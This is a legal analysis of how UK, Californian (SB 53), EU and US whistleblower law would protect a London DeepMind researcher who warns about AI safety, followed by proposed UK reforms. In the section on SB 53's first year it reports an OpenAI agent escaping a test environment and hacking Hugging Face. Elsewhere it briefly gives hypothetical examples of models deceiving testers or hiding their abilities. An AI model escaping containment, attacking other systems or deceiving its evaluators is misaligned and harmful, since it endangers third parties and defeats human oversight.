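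Google hasn't said publicly whether staff in London can use its Californian channel. It could let them do so without a change in UK law.

### Non-disparagement clauses under SB 53

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, or retaliate against her for making one.

Section 43J in UK law makes such a term void but doesn't punish the employer for writing it. Under SB 53, the developer breaks the law by entering into a contract with such a term, even if it never enforces the term. This better addresses the complaint that an unenforceable clause still intimidates people. An employee in California could ask a court to act before anyone threatened her, though Google might argue that a ban on criticism doesn't prevent her from giving facts to the attorney general.

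Even a successful claim wouldn't free her to criticise the company in public. SB 53 limits the contract only where it blocks a disclosure to a permitted recipient, so a clause could still stop her from telling a newspaper that Google's safety culture is a sham.

An older Californian law is closer to what the DeepMind protesters want. Section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code bars employers from requiring staff, as a condition of employment, to sign a non-disparagement agreement that denies them the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. The section doesn't limit whom they may tell. It mainly concerns harassment and discrimination but extends to other conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. It wouldn't protect criticism of a lawful product launch or military contract.

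### Proving retaliation

SB 53 divides the burden of proof in the employee's favour. She must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose Google dismisses the researcher after her report and says her work was poor. The judge thinks both the report and the poor work contributed to the dismissal, and that there is a 60% chance Google would have dismissed her without the report. She should win in California, because 60% falls well short of the clear and convincing evidence Google would need. In a British unfair dismissal claim, she would lose if the tribunal thought poor work was the main reason.

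The difference is smaller when the employer penalises a worker without dismissing them. A British worker then needs to show only that the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on how they were treated, which is close to the first step of the Californian test. Some dismissed employees can also use this easier British test under *Timis v Osipov*.

A covered employee can ask a California court for a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rules. The court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights, and the injunction stays in force during any appeal. SB 53 doesn't have the seven-day deadline that UK law sets for interim relief applications, and its test is easier to meet.

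The court may also order the developer to pay a successful employee's legal fees, whereas a whistleblower who wins in Britain normally has to pay her own lawyers. But UK law expressly provides for uncapped compensation, while SB 53's whistleblower sections don't list damages. A court would probably still award them, because those sections refer to civil actions and leave remedies under other Californian laws available.

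The Act's civil penalties, up to $1m per violation, apply when a large developer fails to publish or report what the Act requires, makes misleading statements about risk or doesn't follow its own framework. They don't cover retaliation, and only the attorney general can seek them.

### UK law and SB 53 side by side

| | UK law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Nearly all workers, including many contractors and people who have left | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
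| What the warning may concern | Crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to people, environmental damage, cover-ups and a few other matters | Danger from a catastrophic AI risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules |
| Level of danger | Danger to one person can be enough | Specific and substantial danger, from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1bn of damage |
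| Permitted recipients | Employer, legal adviser, listed regulators and MPs; the press under stricter conditions | People with authority inside the company, the attorney general and federal authorities |
| Contract terms | Void so far as they bar a protected disclosure | Unlawful to make or enforce if they bar a protected disclosure |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not compulsory for AI companies | Compulsory for large frontier developers |
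| Proof after a dismissal | The disclosure must be the only or main reason | The disclosure must be a contributing factor; the company then needs clear and convincing evidence |
| Main remedies | Uncapped compensation, and interim relief within seven days of dismissal | Civil action, injunctions and legal fees |

A safety tester who wants to warn an official about a possible mass-casualty event would be better off under SB 53. Almost everyone else at DeepMind would be better off under UK law, including a tester whose warning has already been ignored and who now wants to tell a newspaper. Neither law protects a researcher who simply thinks that Google should stop working with armies.

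### Whether SB 53 reaches London

SB 53 doesn't specify whether it protects people who work outside California. When a statute doesn't specify this, California courts presume that the Legislature didn't intend it to apply outside the state. The state's Supreme Court applied this presumption in *North Alaska Salmon v Pillsbury* in 1916, holding that a California compensation law didn't cover an injury in Alaska.

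In employment cases, the place of work usually matters most. In *Ward v United Airlines* (2020), the same court held that California's rules about wage statements cover flight crew who work mainly in California, and those who don't work mainly in any one state but have their base there. A researcher who goes to the King's Cross office every day meets neither test. *Ward* concerned a different part of the Labor Code, but a judge would probably start with a similar test.

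The researcher's best argument would be that the unlawful conduct happened in California, for example if executives at Google's headquarters in Mountain View ordered her dismissal or drafted the clause. Some federal trial judges have let people who worked in other states pursue claims over decisions that managers made in California, at least in the early stages of a case.

*Sullivan v Oracle* (2011) makes that argument difficult. Oracle had decided, largely at its Californian headquarters, not to pay overtime to certain instructors. The state's Supreme Court applied California's overtime law to days that visiting instructors worked in the state. But it refused to let them use a Californian statute on unfair business practices to claim overtime for work elsewhere. The court reasoned that adopting a mistaken pay policy wasn't unlawful by itself, and that the employer broke the law only when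 it failed to pay.

The researcher could try to distinguish *Sullivan* by pointing out that SB 53 forbids a developer to "make" or "adopt" an offending policy. If Google's lawyers wrote the non-disparagement policy in California, they arguably broke the Act there. This argument has some chance, but she would still have to persuade the court that the Legislature intended to protect employees abroad.

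#### The employing company

SB 53's whistleblower rules bind only "frontier developers", and the company named in her contract may be a British subsidiary. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the Act's revenue threshold, but the Act doesn't treat every affiliate of a frontier developer as one. The British company may qualify in its own right if it trained Gemini, or began to, but may not if it only employs people who help the American company train it.

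She could instead sue the American company. SB 53 defines a covered employee as an employee with certain responsibilities, and does not specify that the frontier developer must be her direct employer. Google would answer that the Legislature plainly meant the company's own staff.

A London employee would also have to sue in California, because a British employment tribunal can't award remedies under the California Labor Code. Google could then ask the Californian judge to leave the dispute to the English courts, because her contract, her workplace and most of the witnesses are in England.

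It is settled law that Californian statutes are presumed not to apply abroad, but no court appears to have ruled on how that presumption applies to SB 53. The Act would probably protect a researcher who moved to Mountain View for a year against what happened to her there, if her job fitted its definition of a covered employee. A researcher who stays in London should assume that it does not protect her. She can still make a disclosure under UK law about a breach of SB 53 by Google.

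### SB 53's first year

SB 53's whistleblower rules were in force in December 2026. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* dates the text of section 1107 to 1 January 2026, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, still listed the Act among the state's current laws in mid-November. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives 30 September as the governor's deadline for signing this year's bills. New Californian laws usually take effect the following January, so it is worth checking for amendments before relying on the text in 2027.

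No public record shows how many employees have used the protections, and no court appears to have decided a claim under them. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about employees' disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California as only beginning to implement the law, with basic questions still open, such as which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports.

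SB 53 faced its first big test in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident fell below the Act's threshold for compulsory reporting. Most of the Act's definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury.

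An OpenAI employee who had warned the attorney general about the agent might still have had protection. The whistleblower rules require a specific and substantial danger, but they don't require a disaster to have happened already. A covered employee could have argued that a model that breaks out and attacks other companies poses a foreseeable risk of a far larger cyberattack. OpenAI could have replied that one intrusion fell far short of 50 deaths or $1bn of damage.

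On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. OpenAI says it has been open about the incident and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. Neither that report nor *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

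The lawsuit shows why an insider's disclosure could be valuable. Johnson reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about. If that is true, an employee who knew the list could tell the attorney general more than he learned through his subpoenas.

#### Federal attempts to override it

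Congress could pre-empt SB 53 by passing a law that displaces state law on the same subject, and it has considered several such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to most affect laws like SB 53 (*Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Trahan's office said the state frontier laws, including their whistleblower standards, would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

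California could argue that a rule against retaliation regulates employment rather than model development. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive, because the draft exempts laws that apply generally. But if Congress displaced the rest of SB 53, employees would have fewer breaches to report. Transparency International U.S. (2025) made this point in a coalition letter opposing any deal that traded state AI laws for federal whistleblower protection. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thinks its pre-emption makes it harmful overall as written.

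The draft was a starting point for discussion and had not displaced SB 53 by mid-November, when Moses described the Act as current law. Moses notes that the Trump administration is also targeting California's laws, among others, through a Justice Department task force on AI litigation.

### The EU's rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive is broader than SB 53. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and lets them go straight to a public authority. They may go public if the authority doesn't act in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public interest is in imminent danger.

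Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had proper grounds for its actions. No contract can waive these rights. A DeepMind researcher in Paris could rely on the French law implementing the EU directive if her report concerned a breach of EU rules. A general objection to superintelligence wouldn't qualify there either.

A London employee can't rely on the directive, because it works through the national laws of EU member states and the UK left the EU before the deadline for passing them. Google's sale of Gemini in the EU doesn't change this. The EU's rules on AI models apply to models sold there, but the employment protection generally depends on where someone works.

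A London employee can still use the EU AI Office's online reporting tool, which accepts anonymous reports and lets officials send follow-up questions without learning who she is. Whether Google may punish her for using it depends on whether her report meets the UK's legal conditions for disclosures outside the company.

Google has also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers whistleblower protections, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. This gives European officials a reason to ask how Google treats staff anywhere who raise concerns. But the code is an arrangement between companies and regulators, so an employee in London couldn't sue Google for breaking it.

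### The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would cover more people than SB 53. It would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to their employer, federal officials or Congress. The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties, and staff couldn't sign away their rights under it in a contract.

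The bill would still not protect most disclosures to the press. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

The whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act is narrower than SB 53's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would protect employees who lawfully report breaches of federal AI laws. Unlike SB 53, it wouldn't require an anonymous channel or a notice of rights.

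Neither proposal is law, and a London employee probably couldn't rely on either even if Congress passed them. American courts presume that federal statutes don't apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Carnero v Boston Scientific* (2006), an Argentine who worked for the company's Latin American subsidiaries said it had dismissed him for reporting false accounts. A federal appeals court held that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, didn't cover him.

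Another appeals court reached a similar result in *Liu v Siemens* (2014), which involved a compliance officer in China. A researcher employed by Google's British subsidiary would be in much the same position as Carnero unless Congress explicitly covered foreign staff in the new law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 in most respects but has no whistleblower chapter. An earlier version of the bill contained protections for employees, but legislators removed them before it passed. The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

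An employee in New York would have to use the state's general whistleblowing law, section 740 of the Labor Law. It protects reports of suspected lawbreaking and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and it covers former employees and some contractors. In some ways it is more useful than SB 53, because it isn't limited to safety staff or to catastrophes.

Neither New York law is likely to protect a DeepMind researcher who works in London. The RAISE Act gives her no employment rights, and New York courts start by presuming that state statutes don't apply abroad. If she reasonably believes that Google has hidden an incident it must report to New York, she can rely on that breach under UK law, as she could with a breach of SB 53.

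Illinois has followed California more closely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it with California and New York as a state that has enacted a law on frontier AI. Its bill, SB 315, included a notice of rights and an anonymous internal channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It also requires independent audits of large developers, so an outsider could find a failed test even if no employee reports it. Like the other state laws, it is unlikely to let a London researcher bring a claim herself.

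## Proposed changes to UK law and what they would add

American and EU whistleblowing rules give DeepMind's London staff little or no protection, so better protection would have to come from Parliament or ministers. Parliament recently passed two limits on NDAs, which should both start in January 2027, but neither covers warnings about AI safety. The changes that would help these staff most aren't yet law.

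### New limits on NDAs

#### Harassment and discrimination

The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds section 202A to the ERA 1996. The new section voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination at work, or about the employer's response. The UK government's factsheet on the change, *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, says employers can still use NDAs to protect commercially sensitive information.

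Section 202A would override non-disparagement clauses as well as NDAs, but only on those subjects. Suppose a manager tells the researcher that women are too emotional to judge the pathogen test and takes her off the safety team. She could tell a newspaper how he treated her, but section 202A wouldn't let her reveal the disputed test result. A pacifist could describe how Google discriminated against her for her beliefs, if they count as a protected philosophy, but would gain no new right to disclose the terms of the Pentagon agreement.

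Some victims want confidentiality, so the Act lets ministers allow certain "excepted agreements". In a consultation that closed in July 2026, the UK government proposed that a worker should first get independent written advice and then ask for the agreement in writing. She would have 14 days to change her mind. The agreement could cover only incidents that had already happened, and the consultation asked whether it should expire after a period of one to ten years.

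DeepMind's clause would fail most of these tests, because recruits probably sign it without legal advice, it covers things that haven't happened yet, and it never expires. But the tests will apply only where a clause stops someone from speaking about harassment or discrimination.

#### Victims of crime

A different law protects victims of crime. Since October 2025, victims who have signed an NDA can tell certain people about the crime, such as the police or a regulator, for certain purposes. The Victims and Courts Act 2026 will let them tell anyone for any purpose, according to the law firm BDBF's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*. The wording in Wiggin's *NDAs* also covers allegations about how the other party to the NDA responded to the crime.

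The government's draft clause, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, will rarely help an AI researcher, because it applies only if she is a victim of the crime or reasonably believes she is. The official notes to the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* count someone as a victim if witnessing a crime harmed her. A researcher who discovers that colleagues falsified a report to a regulator may have found a crime, but she isn't normally its victim. She would be a victim if a colleague assaulted her to stop her reporting it.

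#### Burnham's announcement and existing contracts

On 24 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that both changes would take effect in January 2027. The government had previously planned to start the harassment rule in September 2027. *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also promises next steps in 2027 on harassment NDAs that silence freelancers and fans, but it doesn't mention AI or safety warnings.

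The Liberal Democrat MP Layla Moran had asked Burnham to act a week earlier. In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, Moran (2026) praised the speed of the response but warned that the commitment still had to be carried out. Anyone planning to rely on either rule should check that it is in force.

The harassment rule will apply only to agreements made after it takes effect. Liguori joined in 2023, so it wouldn't affect her original contract even if she had a harassment complaint. It is less clear whether the new rule for victims of crime will cover older agreements. The current version covers only NDAs signed on or after 1 October 2025, according to UK government guidance. Both rules should apply to any new contracts Google gives existing staff in 2027.

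From January, a worker with a new contract will be able to post on X about harassment without telling her employer first or showing that the post is in the public interest. A researcher who knows that a product could help someone kill thousands of people will still have to meet the conditions in section 43G or 43H. The difference has some justification, because a victim is usually describing her own experience, while the researcher may be revealing technical secrets or misreading a test. But Parliament has just overridden contracts to let people speak about harassment, so it is hard to argue that it can't do the same for warnings about AI.

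### Wynn-Williams's call for a wider ban

Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook executive whom Meta has stopped from promoting her memoir, gave the Orwell Lecture two days after Burnham's announcement. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* quotes her description of being a company's legal target as "one person against a building full of lawyers".

She welcomed Burnham's plan but wanted it to go further, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report. "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak," she said. She argued that AI insiders need protection because parliaments, the press and the courts are outside the companies, and the public relies on people inside who have signed away their right to warn it.

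Louise Haigh, then a backbench MP and now first secretary of state, cited Wynn-Williams's case in the Commons in September 2025 as a reason to pass the Employment Rights Bill (RNZ, 2025). The resulting Act wouldn't free Wynn-Williams to promote her book, because she signed her agreement in 2017 and much of the book is about subjects the Act doesn't cover, such as Facebook's dealings with China.

Parliament could ban non-disparagement clauses in employment contracts but still allow confidentiality clauses. That would give the DeepMind protesters most of what they want, although current staff would still owe Google a duty of loyalty. A ban on all NDAs would go too far, because it would let an engineer leave DeepMind and publish the methods it uses to train Gemini, or the questions that get past a model's safeguards.

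Making such a ban retrospective could be unfair to either side of an existing agreement. Meta paid Wynn-Williams a large sum under an agreement that required her silence, and it could reasonably complain if a new law let her keep the money and speak. The other side might also become free to talk about a victim who had settled partly to protect her own privacy.

Neither problem arises for a clause in an ordinary job contract. DeepMind's recruits don't appear to have received a separate payment for agreeing not to criticise Google, and Google says it won't enforce the clause against leavers. The US Speak Out Act of 2022 similarly stops courts from enforcing non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses in sexual harassment and assault disputes if people agreed to them before the dispute arose, but it doesn't affect settlements. A British ban could cover existing job contracts but protect only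 what people say after it takes effect, so no company would have to repay damages it had already won.

Another option is to give courts express discretion to void non-disclosure clauses in employment contracts. Amendment 281 to the Employment Rights Bill, which the House of Lords debated in May 2025, would have done this. The Green peer Jenny Jones linked it to claims that gagging clauses had helped hide sexual abuse by Mohamed Al Fayed, the former owner of Harrods (Jones (2025), in *Employment Rights Bill Committee Stage Day 4*). Parliament instead passed the narrower rule on harassment and discrimination.

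Giving judges discretion over non-disclosure clauses would protect a DeepMind researcher less than banning the clauses, because she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out how a judge would rule on her contract. The discretion would also need to cover non-disparagement clauses expressly, or Google could argue that a clause forbidding criticism isn't a non-disclosure clause.

### General whistleblowing reform

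The government was reluctant to rewrite whistleblowing law in the Employment Rights Bill and wanted to consult first. Jones objected that the previous government had already done much of the work. But the review that government had commissioned from Grant Thornton reached no overall conclusion on whether the law works. The Act that Parliament passed left most of Part IVA unchanged.

#### A duty to investigate

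The charity Protect has campaigned for a legal duty on employers to investigate whistleblowers' concerns. Whistleblowing law doesn't currently require the researcher's manager to act on her email about the failed pathogen test.

The UK could borrow from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which generally requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and to tell the whistleblower what they have done about it, normally within three months. A British version would need a faster track for urgent cases, because three months is a long time when a dangerous AI model is already on sale.

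Parliament could require employers to take only reasonable steps, which for a weak complaint might mean one conversation and a short written reply. This would answer the possible objection that employers would have to open a formal inquiry whenever an engineer disliked a launch date. A more serious worry is that a company can investigate badly on purpose. If executives released the model knowing about the test, they may appoint someone who will conclude that they were right.

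Even so, under the duty Google would breach a legal obligation if it ignored the researcher's email, and she could disclose that breach without having to prove how dangerous the model was.

#### An Office of the Whistleblower

In 2022, the Conservative MP Mary Robinson and the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer each introduced a bill to create an Office of the Whistleblower. Kramer's bill would also have repealed the Public Interest Disclosure Act and created offences for mistreating whistleblowers. Neither bill became law.

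WhistleblowersUK, which campaigns for such an office, says it still hears most often about health, but that tech and finance are catching up quickly, especially cases about tech and AI. The people who contact a campaign group aren't a random sample, so this is only weak evidence that concerns about AI are becoming more common.

A whistleblowing office could spare the researcher from choosing between the health secretary and Camden council, if the law let it receive reports on any subject and pass them on. It could also step in while she still had her job, whereas she would wait more than a year for a tribunal. The usual objection is that it would duplicate existing regulators without their expertise. That has some force here, because a general office would probably have to ask the AI Security Institute what a failed pathogen test means. Repealing the 1998 Act would also discard a quarter-century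 of court decisions, many of which favour whistleblowers. Parliament could avoid that by creating the office and keeping the existing rights.

### Naming the AI Security Institute as a prescribed person

The easiest reform specific to AI would be to add the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked companies for something similar in 2024. Ministers could add the institute by order, without a new Act, as they did with the Security Industry Authority in June 2026. Because the institute is part of a government department, the order might name the technology secretary and let the institute receive staff reports on the minister's behalf.

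A remit over "the safety and security of advanced AI models" would cover the pathogen test, a model that deceives its testers, and weak protection against the theft of a model's weights. A remit over "compliance with AI legislation" would cover almost nothing, because the UK has no general AI statute.

If the institute had a suitable remit, the researcher could email it the test result on the day she found it, under the same conditions as for any listed regulator. If the institute did nothing, her email would also give her the easiest legal route to the press.

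However, the change would close the gateway for workers who fear a cover-up, which applies only when no prescribed person covers the problem. A researcher with that fear would have to contact the institute first. Most researchers would still be better off overall, because the institute can act on technical details that no newspaper should print.

Google might object that the institute depends on companies' cooperation, and that a company might share less if its employees could report it to the institute. But a company that stopped sharing test results because its staff might contradict them would attract the suspicion it wanted to avoid. The institute could also assign disclosures and testing to different staff.

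The institute also can't order Google to withdraw a model. But it could ask questions, repeat the test and alert ministers or a regulator with legal powers, which is more than the researcher can expect from Camden council.

### Adding AI risk to the list of subjects

Parliament could also add serious AI risk to section 43B, as it recently did with sexual harassment. Lawyers could already fit many harassment complaints under "breach of a legal obligation", so the change mainly made the law clearer.

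Duplication is a fair objection to an AI entry too. The failed pathogen test would qualify with or without new words. The entry would help mainly with three kinds of warning:

- **Improbable disasters.** A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could avoid the argument over what "likely" means.
- **Harm that isn't physical.** An AI agent that could empty thousands of bank accounts may not endanger anyone's health, and a flaw that makes this possible may not break a law.
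- **Early signs of losing control.** A model that hides its abilities from testers hasn't yet endangered anyone, and Google might call any later danger speculative.

The main difficulty is defining "serious AI risk". If it meant any risk that a sincere person considers serious, it could cover every dispute about a product launch. Parliament could borrow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a high threshold. This narrow definition would not remove any protection that British law already gives, because the new entry would be added to the existing ones.

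A simpler amendment might work better. Parliament could say that a danger includes a real possibility of serious harm, even if the harm is unlikely. That would settle the doubt about *Kraus v Penna* for engineers in AI, nuclear power and drug safety, and Parliament wouldn't have to define artificial intelligence. The amendment wouldn't help with purely financial harm.

None of these changes would protect a general opinion about the race to superintelligence or a moral objection to a lawful military contract. In 2019 a parliamentary group wanted to go further and protect disclosures about harmful violations of ethics, but a tribunal would then have to decide whether selling AI to the Pentagon is unethical, a question judges have good reason to avoid.

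### A British version of SB 53

The government promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to seek laws placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 and again in 2025 to create an AI Authority, which could have become an obvious body for staff to contact. But the UK still has no general AI statute, and Wynn-Williams's call to protect AI insiders didn't include a draft law.

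A UK statute modelled on California's SB 53 could require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and give staff an anonymous reporting channel. British regulators don't enforce SB 53, but under a UK version a DeepMind researcher could report a skipped safety test to an official with the power to fine Google.

Parliament could also copy California's ban on *making* a contract that bars protected disclosures, because voiding a term doesn't always stop employers from using it. The employment barrister Georgina Calvert-Lee still sees "over-reaching" NDAs in settlement agreements and wants legislation to make employers stop using them (So, 2026, *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals*). A fine, or a duty to state in every contract that whistleblowing law overrides it, would deal more directly with the fear that DeepMind's staff describe.

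Parliament shouldn't copy SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee, which would leave out many people UK law can already protect. A British statute should add to Part IVA's protections for everyone Part IVA covers. Otherwise, a company could argue that Parliament meant AI workers to use only the narrower scheme.

### Leaks, trade secrets and candour

Employers would have three further objections to most of these reforms. One is that more protection would lead to more leaks of dangerous detail. An anxious researcher might publish the exact prompts that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen. This is a good argument against relaxing the rules on going public, but it also supports giving staff an expert official to tell, because people are more likely to go to the press when they can't find anyone else who will listen.

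Employers also worry about trade secrets. A report to the AI Security Institute might describe an unreleased model, and freedom of information law lets anyone ask a government department for what it holds. The law's exemptions for commercial secrets, confidential information and national security should cover most of what a researcher would send. Google already trusts the institute's staff with sensitive material when it lets them test its models.

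A harder objection to answer is that staff may become less candid. If a tester thinks her message "this launch scares me" may end up with a regulator, she may stop writing such messages, and the team will lose an early warning. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1982 through CHIRP, a confidential programme that lets pilots and other staff report mistakes and publishes the lessons without their names. An AI scheme could do the same, and could request test results and decisions without collecting every remark colleagues made about them.

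Such a scheme wouldn't remove the problem completely. A small team can often guess who made a report, and some colleagues will resent that person even if the regulator never names them. But staff also stop writing frank messages when they expect managers to ignore or punish them.
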